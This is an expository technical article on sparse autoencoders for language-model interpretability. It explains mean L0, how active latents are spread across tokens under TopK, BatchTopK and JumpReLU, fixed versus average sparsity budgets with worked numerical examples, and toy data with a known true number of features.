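# Mean L0 and the spread of active latents across tokens in sparse dictionaries

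## Dictionaries, active latents and the mean L0

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as sums of a few learned directions. The full set of directions is called a sparse dictionary. Researchers train these dictionaries to find out what a model represents at some point in its computation, because learned directions are meaningful more often than individual numbers in an activation. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) examined an English answer that contained unwanted Chinese text. They found one strongly active direction for Chinese, and suppressing it fixed the problem.

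A dictionary's sparsity is the number of directions it uses on each token. Papers usually report it as a single average, the mean L0, and rank dictionaries by how well they reconstruct activations at a given mean L0.

### From a token to a code

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it. In Pythia-70M, the small open model used in the main experiments of *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the vector has 512 entries, so a passage of 128 tokens yields 128 vectors of 512 numbers at each layer. A sparse autoencoder is trained on a large collection of these vectors from one layer.

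Write $x$ for one of these vectors. The encoder turns it into a code $f(x)$, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The expression inside the brackets gives one number, the pre-activation, for every entry of the dictionary. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ as a detector for one direction. The activation rule $\sigma$ then sets most of the pre-activations to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining nonzero number by the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the learned direction, and adds up the results. The dictionary has far more directions than $x$ has entries, with 16 to 64 times as many in *Qwen-Scope*.

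A latent is one learned direction together with its activation value $f_i(x)$. Many papers say "feature" instead. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer "latent" because it keeps what the autoencoder has learned apart from the concepts that the language model supposedly represents. A latent is active on a token when its value there is above zero. The per-token count is the number of active latents on one token, which is the L0 of that token's code:

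$$\|f(x)\|_0 = \text{the number of } i \text{ with } f_i(x) > 0.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. This objective alone would favour using as many latents as possible, so every kind of dictionary needs a way to limit how many are active.

### The average and what researchers plot against it

The mean L0 is the expected number of active latents per token, $\mathbb{E}_x\|f(x)\|_0$. In practice, researchers estimate it by averaging over an evaluation set, so the result depends on which tokens they include. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, averaged over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding padding, start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens.

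The same number comes out if one sums over latents instead of tokens. Let $p_i$ be the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\|f(x)\|_0 = \sum_i p_i .$$

A latent that fires on a tenth of all tokens adds 0.1 to the mean L0, regardless of which tokens they are. If 100 latents are each active on 1% of tokens, their mean L0 is 1 whether every token has exactly one active latent or one token in a hundred has all 100 and the rest have none. Makhzani and Frey (2014) made a similar criticism of older training methods for image data in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. Those methods kept each unit's activity low across the training set as a whole, which did not guarantee a sparse code for any particular input.

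Mean L0 needs a measure of fidelity beside it, since a dictionary with no active latents would be perfectly sparse and useless. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the error of always predicting the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation. Some papers instead report variance explained, which is 1 minus this value. Both expectations are taken over tokens, so a few tokens with very large errors can outweigh many with small ones.

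Unlike FVU, delta loss depends on whether the language model uses the part of the activation that the dictionary lost. To measure it, the researcher replaces the original activation with $\hat{x}$, lets the later layers run, and records how much the next-token prediction loss rises. The two measures do not always change together. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on Qwen3-1.7B with targets of 80 and 160 active latents. The higher target barely changed the variance explained but generally improved delta loss.

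Papers sometimes convert delta loss into a percentage of "loss recovered", measured against a model whose activation is replaced by zeros. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high percentage. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026), one dictionary evaluated on the small model Pythia-160m raised the loss by 0.404 and still scored 94.5%.

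To draw a sparsity–fidelity curve, researchers fix the activation rule and the dictionary size, train several dictionaries at different levels of sparsity, and plot FVU or delta loss against mean L0. Two of the dictionaries that Yin and colleagues evaluated have 4,096 latents and were trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160m with the TopK rule, explained below. The delta loss is 0.125 at 160 active latents per token and 0.010 at 640. The curve falls to the right because reconstruction improves as more latents are active. If one rule's curve lies below another's, researchers usually consider the lower one better, because its error is smaller at the same mean L0.

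That verdict requires dictionaries of equal size. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active latent per token, by having a direction for every possible activation, but nobody would learn anything from it. The verdict also requires points at equal mean L0, which are not always available. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), two dictionaries with about 32 active latents per token explained 68% of the variance, and one of another type, which had settled near 100, explained 76%, so the results don't show which type is better. Gao and colleagues addressed this problem by interpolating between trained dictionaries with straight segments on logarithmic axes. He and colleagues plotted fidelity against the target L0, which differs from the actual mean L0 if training misses its target.

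### Four ways to choose the active latents

A small example shows how the rules differ. Here are made-up pre-activations for three tokens and five latents.

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

In practice, each rule is used to train a separate encoder, which produces its own pre-activations. Applying all four rules to one table compares only the selection step.

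**ReLU** sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest, so tokens A, B and C get 3, 4 and 5 active latents. The sparsity comes from training, where the loss includes an L1 penalty equal to a coefficient $\lambda$ times the sum of the activation values. For these three tokens the penalty would be $1.2\lambda$, $4.3\lambda$ and $6.5\lambda$. The encoder learns to reduce it by pushing weak pre-activations below zero, so a trained ReLU dictionary would have fewer active latents than this table shows. But the penalty depends on the size of the values rather than their number, so it also shrinks the latents that ought to be active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe how shrinking all the activation values and lengthening the decoder directions to match lowers the penalty without changing the count or the reconstruction. The usual fix is to hold the directions at unit length.

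**TopK** keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations of each token and needs no sparsity penalty. With $k=2$, token A keeps 0.9 and 0.2, token B keeps 2.0 and 1.4, and token C keeps 2.5 and 1.8. Every token has 2 active latents, although A's second latent is weaker than each of the three that C discards. Makhzani and Frey introduced the rule for images, and Gao and colleagues scaled it up for language models.

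**BatchTopK**, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the number of active latents can vary by token. The version in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies ReLU, flattens the batch into one list, keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero. With three tokens and $k=2$, it keeps the six largest values: 2.5, 2.0, 1.8, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9. Token A gets 1 latent, B gets 2 and C gets 3.

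Pooling makes a token's code depend on which other tokens happen to share its batch. That is awkward once training is over and someone wants to run a single sentence. So at inference Bussmann and colleagues replace the selection with one global threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest value that survived:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) \mid z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big],$$

where $z_{ij}(X)$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$ after selection. In the example the smallest survivor is 0.9. If a second batch had a smallest survivor of 1.1, $\theta$ would be 1.0.

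**JumpReLU** gives every latent its own threshold $\theta_i$, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. If the thresholds are 1.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, token A has no active latents, and its reconstruction is just the decoder's constant term $b_{\text{dec}}$. Token B keeps 2.0 and 0.6 but loses 1.4, because latent 2 has a threshold of 1.5, and token C keeps four active latents.

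The thresholds are learned, and the penalty, $\lambda\|f(x)\|_0$, counts active latents directly, so each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, whatever the token. The count changes in jumps, so a tiny shift in a threshold usually leaves it unchanged and provides no gradient for training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that the loss averaged over many tokens does change smoothly, and they estimate its gradient from the pre-activations that fall in a narrow window around each threshold. A threshold stops moving when a barely active latent reduces the reconstruction error by $\lambda$ on average.

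| Rule | Token A | Token B | Token C | Mean L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| TopK, $k=2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| BatchTopK, $k=2$, in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| JumpReLU | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

### Fixing the count, fixing the average, steering the average

Of the four, only TopK fixes the number of active latents per token. A token still gets fewer than $k$ if the code also applies ReLU and fewer than $k$ pre-activations are positive, but Gao and colleagues found that the $k$ largest were almost always positive at reasonable values of $k$.

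BatchTopK fixes the mean L0 only during training. With the threshold of 1.0 from the example, token A loses its one latent at inference and the mean L0 falls from 2 to 1.67. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar but larger drop in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They worked with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but reconstruct the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks across many layers. Their BatchTopK variant activated 360 latents per token in training and about 289 at inference. They attribute the drop to thresholds that were too high. They estimated a separate threshold for each latent and left out batches in which it never fired, so the estimate came from the batches where it was most active. A single global threshold should avoid this bias, because every batch has a smallest activation among those BatchTopK keeps. The change in mean L0 can also be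 small. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists BatchTopK dictionaries for eight language models with mean L0 between 63.0 and 65.2, against a target of 64.

In their basic forms, ReLU and JumpReLU control only the average number of active latents. The researcher picks a penalty $\lambda$, trains the dictionary, and then measures the resulting mean L0. To match JumpReLU to $k$ of 16, 32 and 64 on the small model GPT-2, Bussmann and colleagues had to set $\lambda$ to 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008, respectively.

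JumpReLU dictionaries can also be trained towards a target number of active latents, $L^\star$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and later McDougall and colleagues, penalise the squared gap between the count and $L^\star$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ended close to their targets, but when Zhuo and colleagues used the same kind of penalty, their count stalled at 452 because the penalty's gradient shrinks as the count approaches the target.

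The squared penalty has another consequence, which is easy to miss. Both papers write it for each token's own count $N$, and averaged over tokens it splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(N-L^\star)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(N) + \big(\mathbb{E}[N]-L^\star\big)^2 .$$

This penalty therefore depends on the spread as well as the mean. With a target of 2, the JumpReLU counts in the example (0, 2 and 4) give an average penalty of 8/3, while TopK's 2, 2 and 2 would give zero. The plain penalty $\lambda\|f(x)\|_0$ has the same average for both. Two JumpReLU dictionaries with equal mean L0 may therefore have trained under quite different pressure to activate a similar number of latents on each token.

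Fixed-count and variable-count dictionaries are both in current use. *Qwen-Scope* consists of TopK dictionaries with $k$ of 50 or 100, while *Gemma Scope 2* and the Qwen3 dictionaries of He and colleagues use JumpReLU. Gao and colleagues argued for TopK but thought that forcing exactly $k$ latents on every token was probably suboptimal, and that ideally the constraint would be on the expected count.

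Three of the four rules in the example have a mean L0 of 2, so they would share a horizontal position on a sparsity–fidelity plot. Yet one of them gives token A no active latents, and another gives it as many as token C. In real dictionaries, which tokens get many active latents, which get few, and how large is the difference? And is it fair to compare two dictionaries at equal mean L0 if only one can allocate its active latents to the tokens where they help most?

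## What theory says about an average budget and a per-token budget

The mean L0 depends only on how often each latent fires, but the spread of the per-token count also depends on which latents fire on the same tokens.

### The mean and the variance of the count

Let $a_i$ be 1 on tokens where latent $i$ is active and 0 on all others. The per-token count is $N=\sum_i a_i$. Its mean is the sum of the firing frequencies $p_i$, and its variance is

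$$\mathrm{Var}(N)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(a_i,a_j).$$

The covariance of two latents is the share of tokens on which both are active, minus $p_i p_j$, the share expected if they were active independently.

When 100 latents are each active on 1% of tokens, as in the earlier example, the mean L0 is 1 and the terms $p_i(1-p_i)$ add up to 0.99, however the activations are spread across tokens. If every token has exactly one active latent, no two latents are active together, so each of the 9,900 ordered pairs contributes −0.0001 and the variance is 0.99 − 0.99 = 0. If all 100 latents are active on one token in a hundred and none are active on the rest, each pair contributes 0.0099 and the variance is 0.99 + 98.01 = 99.

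If latents fired independently, every covariance would be zero and the variance would be $\sum_i p_i-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is never more than the mean. With a mean L0 of 32, the standard deviation would be at most $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, and nearly every token would have between 15 and 49 active latents. Dense latents would narrow this range, since a latent that is active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to the mean but only 0.25 to the variance. A wider spread shows that latents tend to fire together. Bussmann and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries with $k$ of 16, 32 and 64, and found that a single dictionary had one active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. That range is far too wide for independent latents at any of those settings.

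The identity doesn't explain why latents fire together. Some may represent concepts that often occur together, but the tokens may also be of different kinds. Suppose half of all tokens have 8 active latents on average, the other half have 24, and within each half the latents fire independently. The variance is then at most 8 in one half and 24 in the other, or 16 on average. Each half's mean is also 8 away from the overall mean of 16, which adds $8^2=64$ to the variance. The standard deviation can therefore reach 8.9, compared with at most 4 if the latents fired independently across all tokens.

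In a TopK dictionary the number of active latents never varies, so the covariances must sum to $-\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$. Whenever one latent becomes active, another drops out. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines the latents that disappear when compatible adjectives are added to a prompt about a noun. It points out that this is unavoidable with TopK, because the dictionary can't add latents for the adjectives and keep all of the noun's. The effect on a single pair of latents is tiny. With 12,288 equally frequent latents, the average correlation between two of them is −1/12,287.

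### Least error under each budget

To compare TopK's budget for each token with BatchTopK's average budget, let $e_x(k;D)$ be the smallest reconstruction error that a dictionary $D$ can reach on activation $x$ with at most $k$ active latents. With a per-token budget, the least possible mean error is

$$E_{\text{token}}(k)=\min_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[e_x(k;D)\big].$$

With an average budget, the count $k(x)$ may depend on the activation:

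$$E_{\text{avg}}(k)=\min_{D,\;k(\cdot)}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[e_x(k(x);D)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_x[k(x)]\le k.$$

Giving every token the same $k$ latents satisfies the average constraint too. The best solution under the average budget therefore can't be worse than the best under the per-token budget, whatever the data and the dictionary size:

$$E_{\text{avg}}(k)\le E_{\text{token}}(k).$$

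Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use the same kind of argument for a different restriction, that each latent must match a single concept. They treat mean L0 as the length of a message and mean squared error as its distortion, and show that tightening the restriction can only raise mean L0 or the error. Their work also gives a reason for caution about the inequality above, which covers only error. When concepts often occur together, the dictionary with the least error mixes them within single latents, so a lower curve on a sparsity–fidelity plot may come with latents that are harder to interpret.

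The inequality also doesn't determine how large the advantage is, and it can be zero. In Mencattini and colleagues' toy model, an activation is a sum of orthogonal, unit-length concept directions. If every latent matches one concept, each concept left out adds 1 to the token's squared error, so the mean error plus the mean L0 equals the average number of concepts present. Moving an active latent from one token to another therefore doesn't change the mean error, as long as neither token has more active latents than concepts.

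In this model, a fixed count increases error only when it gives some tokens more latents than they have concepts. Suppose half of the tokens contain two concepts and half contain six. Four latents per token is two more than the first group needs and two fewer than the second group needs, so the mean error is 1. Giving each token as many latents as it has concepts keeps the mean L0 at 4 and reduces the error to zero.

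Real activations may differ in a similar way. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) argues that the number of active latents should vary with the complexity of the structure on which each activation lies. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove that if the activations near $x$ vary in $m$ independent directions and each may use only $K<m$ latents, the dictionary has to use different sets of latents for activations that are close together to keep the error low. This is because one set of $K$ latents can reconstruct only a $K$-dimensional region. For example, if the activations fill a small disc and each may use one latent, the dictionary needs many directions to cover the disc, and two very similar activations may share no latent. An average budget could give such activations more latents by using fewer where the structure is simpler.

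### What a trained encoder can reach

In practice, the encoder computes each token's code in one step, using a linear map and a simple activation rule, instead of searching for the best possible code. The result is usually worse than the best code, and the difference is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that such an encoder can't recover every sparse code, even when the activation contains enough information to do so.

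Their illustration has three possible sources, at most two of which are active at once, and two-dimensional activations. The correct codes lie on three different planes in three-dimensional space, one for each pair of sources. But the encoder's pre-activations are a linear function of a two-dimensional activation, so they all lie on one plane, and the activation rule can't move every point from that plane to its correct code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that a gap of zero requires an encoder expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

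The learned directions can also be poor. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders with FISTA, an algorithm that computes each activation's code separately through repeated small corrections. On synthetic data with enough dimensions for exact recovery, FISTA reached a nearly perfect correlation with the true features, while the autoencoders stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder with FISTA but keeping its directions still did worse than learning the directions with FISTA as well.

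A trained dictionary's error is the theoretical minimum plus some excess, and theory ranks only the minimums. A BatchTopK dictionary will have a larger error than a TopK dictionary if its excess is larger by more than its theoretical advantage.

A second problem is that a TopK *encoder* isn't a special case of a threshold encoder, even though every fixed-count *code* satisfies the average constraint. In the made-up table of the previous section, TopK with $k=2$ keeps latent 1 on token A, where its value is 0.9, and drops it on token C, where its value is 1.1. No threshold for latent 1, shared or not, can do that. A threshold encoder would need different pre-activations to produce the same codes, and a linear map may not be able to produce them. The nested-constraints argument therefore holds for an ideal choice of codes but doesn't guarantee anything about two trained encoders.

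### One price or many

Lagrange multipliers give another way to see the difference. The multiplier of a constraint is the rate at which the best achievable result would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. Here it is the rate at which the lowest achievable error would fall as more latents were allowed to be active.

In their appendix, Lubana and colleagues write out the constraint that each activation rule imposes. TopK has one constraint per token, and so one multiplier $\lambda_x$ per token. BatchTopK has a single constraint on the batch, and so a single multiplier $\lambda$ that all its tokens share. They use this to work out what each rule assumes about the data, including that the distribution of counts is the same at every position in a text. But it also shows where a fixed count loses error. Treating the count as a continuous number, the two conditions for an optimum are

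$$-\frac{\partial e_x}{\partial k}(k)=\lambda_x \ \ \text{(per token)}, \qquad -\frac{\partial e_x}{\partial k}\big(k(x)\big)=\lambda \ \ \text{(shared)}.$$

A per-token budget does not allow latents to be moved between tokens, even though one more latent may reduce the error a lot on one token and hardly at all on another. With a shared budget, latents should move to the tokens where they reduce the error most, until the last latent on each token reduces it by the same amount. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) applies the same reasoning to text compression. It divides a limited number of compressed tokens among the segments of a text and concludes that denser segments should get more. The argument assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each further latent on a token helps less than the one before. This is plausible but not certain, because two latents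 may be useful only in combination.

BatchTopK ranks latents by activation value and doesn't calculate how much error each one removes. It finds the solution that applies the same threshold on error removed to every token only if ranking by activation value agrees with ranking by error removed.

JumpReLU comes closer to using an actual price, the $\lambda$ in its penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive how the expected loss changes with the threshold $\theta_i$ of a latent:

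$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i}=\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[I_i(x)\,\big|\,\pi_i(x)=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x)=2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x}).$$

Here $\pi_i(x)$ is the latent's pre-activation, $d_i$ is its direction, and $p_i(\theta_i)$, which in this formula is a probability density, measures how often the pre-activation lands right at the threshold. To see what $I_i$ means, let $r$ be the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained. Adding latent $i$ with value $\theta_i$ changes the squared error from $\|r\|^2$ to $\|r-\theta_i d_i\|^2$, a reduction of

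$$2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot r-\theta_i^2\|d_i\|^2 .$$

This is exactly $I_i$, under the authors' convention that a latent right at its threshold counts as half active in $\hat{x}$. Raising the threshold loses this reduction on the tokens that fall below it and saves $\lambda$ on each of them, which is why the threshold settles where the two are equal on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[I_i(x)\,\big|\,\pi_i(x)=\theta_i\big]=\lambda .$$

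At its threshold, each latent therefore reduces the error by the same amount, $\lambda$, but only on average over tokens. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and a latent lands at its threshold equally often in computer code and in prose. If it removes 0.018 of error in code and 0.002 in prose, the average is 0.01 and the threshold doesn't change. The error would fall, at the same mean L0, if the latent fired a little more readily in code and a little less readily in prose, but a single threshold per latent can't do this. A penalty on the squared deviation of the number of active latents moves even further from an equal trade-off across tokens, because activating a latent then adds more to the penalty on a token that already has many.

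### Easy and hard tokens

A worked example shows how much a shared budget can save. Suppose half of all tokens are easy and half are hard, and that four more latents always halve the error:

$$e_{\text{easy}}(k)=10\cdot 2^{-k/4}, \qquad e_{\text{hard}}(k)=160\cdot 2^{-k/4}.$$

With 16 latents on every token, the error is 0.625 on an easy token and 10 on a hard one, for a mean of 5.31. Moving one latent from the easy token to the hard one raises the easy token's error by 0.12 and lowers the hard token's by 1.59. Further moves lower the mean error until the easy token has 8 latents and the hard one has 24. Both errors are then 2.5, and another latent would reduce the error equally on either token. The mean L0 is still 16, but the mean error has fallen by more than half. A fixed count would need about 20.3 latents per token to match that error.

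On a sparsity–fidelity plot, this would make the variable count look clearly better. An alternative measure divides each token's error by its starting error, which is 10 or 160 with no active latents, and averages the resulting percentages.

| Latents on easy / hard tokens | Mean L0 | Error on easy / hard tokens | Mean error | Mean of the relative errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 16 | 16 | 0.625 / 10 | 5.31 | 6.25% |
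| 8 / 24 | 16 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 2.5 | 13.3% |
| 20.3 / 20.3 | 20.3 | 0.29 / 4.71 | 2.5 | 2.9% |

The fixed count is now better, at 6.25% against 13.3%. With only 8 latents, the easy tokens keep a quarter of their starting error, and the hard tokens' improvement from 6.25% to 1.6% doesn't make up for it. The codes and reconstructions are the same as before, so which allocation is better depends on how the error is weighted across tokens.

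This is consistent with the nested-constraints argument, because counts of 8 and 24 are optimal for the plain mean error and need not be optimal for another measure. For mean relative error, both types of token have the same curve, $2^{-k/4}$, so the best allocation under an average budget is 16 latents each, and a variable count can at best match the fixed count.

A variable count can still help with relative errors if some tokens need more latents for the same proportional improvement. Suppose easy tokens halve their error with every 2 latents and hard tokens with every 8. With 16 latents each, the relative errors are 0.4% and 25%, or 12.7% on average. Counts of 10 and 22 give 3.1% and 14.9%, or 9.0% on average. A token can be hard because it starts with a larger error or because it has a more complicated structure. When each token's error is measured relative to its own starting point,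 only the second is a reason to vary the count.

The FVU has the same dependence. In the first version of the example, with a mean starting error of 85, the FVU is 6.25% for the fixed count and 2.9% for counts of 8 and 24, so it ranks the two dictionaries as the plain mean does. Calculating an unexplained fraction for each token and then averaging the fractions could reverse the ranking.

One can give each token a weight $w_x$ and minimise $\mathbb{E}_x[w_x e_x(k(x))]$. The last latent on each token should then reduce the weighted error by the same amount, $-w_x\,\partial e_x/\partial k=\lambda$. Plain squared error sets every weight to 1, and relative error divides each token's error by its starting error. Delta loss weights errors by their effect on the language model's predictions, which may have little to do with their size. Neither plain squared error nor relative error is correct for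 every purpose, but one argument for relative error is that most language models rescale each token's activation before a layer uses it, so an error of a given size matters less on an activation with a large norm.

### Do larger activations matter more?

All of this assumes that the rule can find the most useful latents. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats the choice as a matching problem. Given a batch of $B$ tokens and a dictionary of $F$ latents, the aim is to choose at most $M$ of the $B\times F$ possible matches so that the reconstruction error is as small as possible. This problem has no obvious quick solution, because the pre-activations do not directly measure how much each match would reduce the error. Ayonrinde therefore assumes that the largest pre-activations are likely to make the most important contributions,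 and calls this the Monotonic Importance Heuristic.

With the heuristic, the solution keeps the $M$ largest values in the batch. Ayonrinde calls this Mutual Choice, and it closely resembles BatchTopK. TopK adds the constraint that each token has at most $k$ matches. Ayonrinde also proposes Feature Choice, which instead limits how many tokens each latent can match.

TopK also relies on the heuristic, but it only compares latents within a single token. Pooling adds comparisons between tokens. JumpReLU needs a weaker version of the heuristic, as Ayonrinde notes, because each latent has its own threshold, so latents with naturally small values aren't compared against latents with large ones.

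The heuristic is exactly right in the special case where the directions are orthogonal and have length one, and each latent's value is the activation's component along that latent's direction. A latent with value $v$ then reduces the squared error by $v^2$, so the largest values are the most useful, whichever token they occur on. All of JumpReLU's thresholds would settle at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and BatchTopK's global threshold $\theta$ would correspond to a penalty of $\theta^2$ per active latent.

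A dictionary with many more directions than dimensions can't have them all at right angles, and the rule can fail when directions overlap. For example, the activation $x=(3,0,1)$ might be reconstructed from the directions $d_1=(1,0,0)$, $d_2=(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $d_3=(0,0,1)$. Their dot products with $x$ give the latents values of 3, 2.4 and 1. Using latent 1 alone leaves a squared error of 1. Adding latent 2, which has the next-largest value, raises the error to 6.76, because latent 1 already accounts for the part of $x$ that latent 2 detects. Adding latent 3 instead would reduce the error to zero. A trained encoder can avoid many such mistakes, but O'Neill and colleagues' theorem implies that it can't avoid them all.

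Some evidence suggests that training makes the heuristic roughly true, within limits. Gao and colleagues took trained TopK dictionaries and changed the number of latents they kept at test time. Up to the $k$ used in training, each additional latent, taken largest first, improved the reconstruction. Slightly beyond $k$ the error still fell, but with more latents it rose substantially, even though the added latents had positive values. This shows that largest-first is a workable order within the range the encoder was trained for, but not that it is the best one.

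Activation size also partly reflects which directions vary most. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines dictionaries with 8,192 latents and $k=64$ at the start of training, on activations from the DNA model Evo 1. The variance of a latent's pre-activation depends on how well the latent lines up with the few directions in which activations vary most. Latents that sometimes reached the top 64 had a median variance 2.9 times that of latents that never did. A latent that follows the same pattern as a stronger one, but with a smaller amplitude, peaks at the same moments and never outranks it, even if its contribution would have been useful.

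In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a related problem they suspected in BatchTopK, where rare latents with very large values crowd out weaker but more informative ones. They call this the "activation lottery". Their alternative first scores every latent over the whole batch, for instance by the overall size of its pre-activations, and lets only the highest-scoring latents compete. They trained dictionaries with both methods on layer 6 of Pythia-160M.

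BatchTopK had the lowest reconstruction error, but with a suitably restricted pool, the alternative allowed a simple classifier using only a few latents to detect known concepts more accurately. It also showed less absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire in some cases because a more specific latent fires instead. On synthetic data with both rare, strong features and common, weak ones, BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance and the alternative did much worse, although its training was unstable.

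These results support the heuristic for reconstruction error, which is all that it is meant to predict, and count against using it as a guide to which latents are worth having. The test is only partial, since the restricted pool still selects its members' largest values. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) changes the ranking itself. It keeps the $k$ latents with the largest

$$z_i+\beta\,z_i\,\big|\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\,\big|_i,$$

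where $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, and the gradient estimates how strongly the language model's prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to a change along its direction. With $\beta=0$ this is ordinary TopK. With a large $\beta$, a small activation can outrank a larger one if the predictions are more sensitive to it.

### Scaling every activation to the same length

The length of an activation affects both how much its errors count and which latents a pooled rule selects. Suppose two activations point in the same direction and one is four times as long. If the encoder has no constant term, the longer one's pre-activations are four times as large, for example 4.0, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 against 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With $k=2$, BatchTopK keeps the four largest values, which gives three latents to the long activation and one to the short one. This is sensible for plain squared error, since the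 same relative error adds 16 times as much to the loss on the long activation, even though the long activation is no more complex than the short one.

Gao et al. and Ayonrinde both scale every activation to length one before training. This divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation, so the two activations become identical and get two latents each. If the hard tokens in the worked example were hard only because their activations were four times as long, this scaling would remove the whole difference between 10 and 160, and a variable count would have no advantage. Rajamanoharan et al. instead divide all activations by one constant so that the mean squared length over the dataset is one, which preserves the ratio of 16 to 1. How much a variable count can help therefore depends on which kind of normalisation a paper uses.

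A long activation can also be easy to reconstruct. Ayonrinde expects the BOS token to be easy because its activation is the same every time, so in principle one latent is enough. If that activation is also very long, its large pre-activations would give the token latents it doesn't need, unless training suppresses them.

With lengths equalised, the evidence that a variable count helps is mixed. Gao and colleagues replaced the fixed count with a fixed threshold at test time, in dictionaries trained to work at several values of $k$ at once. The two curves of error against mean L0 almost coincided, so letting the count vary gained practically nothing. But those dictionaries were trained with fixed counts, and nothing in their training made activation values comparable between tokens. Ayonrinde trained with pooled selection from the start, on layer 6 of GPT-2, and found better loss recovered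 than with TopK at the same mean L0. Differences in length can't explain that advantage, but some of it may come from an additional loss term that Ayonrinde used to keep rarely active latents in use.

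## Toy data in which the true number of active features is known

Nobody knows how many latents should be active for a real activation, so researchers need synthetic data to check directly whether a dictionary uses too many or too few. They pick a set of directions to serve as the true features, choose at random which ones are present in each sample, and add those together. A good dictionary should end up with one latent for each true feature.

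### A mean L0 that is correct

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, used such data to argue that the mean L0 has a correct value and isn't a free choice. Their main toy model has 50 features, all at right angles to one another, in a space of 100 dimensions. The most common feature is present in 34.5% of samples and the rarest in 5%, with the rest spaced evenly between. A random correlation matrix makes some pairs occur together more often than chance and others less often. A companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, gives the strength of a present feature as 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. About 11 features are present in an average sample, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this number the true L0. (The stated probabilities add up to slightly less, about 9.9.)

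The BatchTopK dictionaries had 50 latents and were trained on 15 million samples. With a mean L0 of 11, every latent matched one feature. With a mean L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of several features, and the latents for common features were the worst. With a mean L0 of 18, many latents matched one feature, but others were mixtures.

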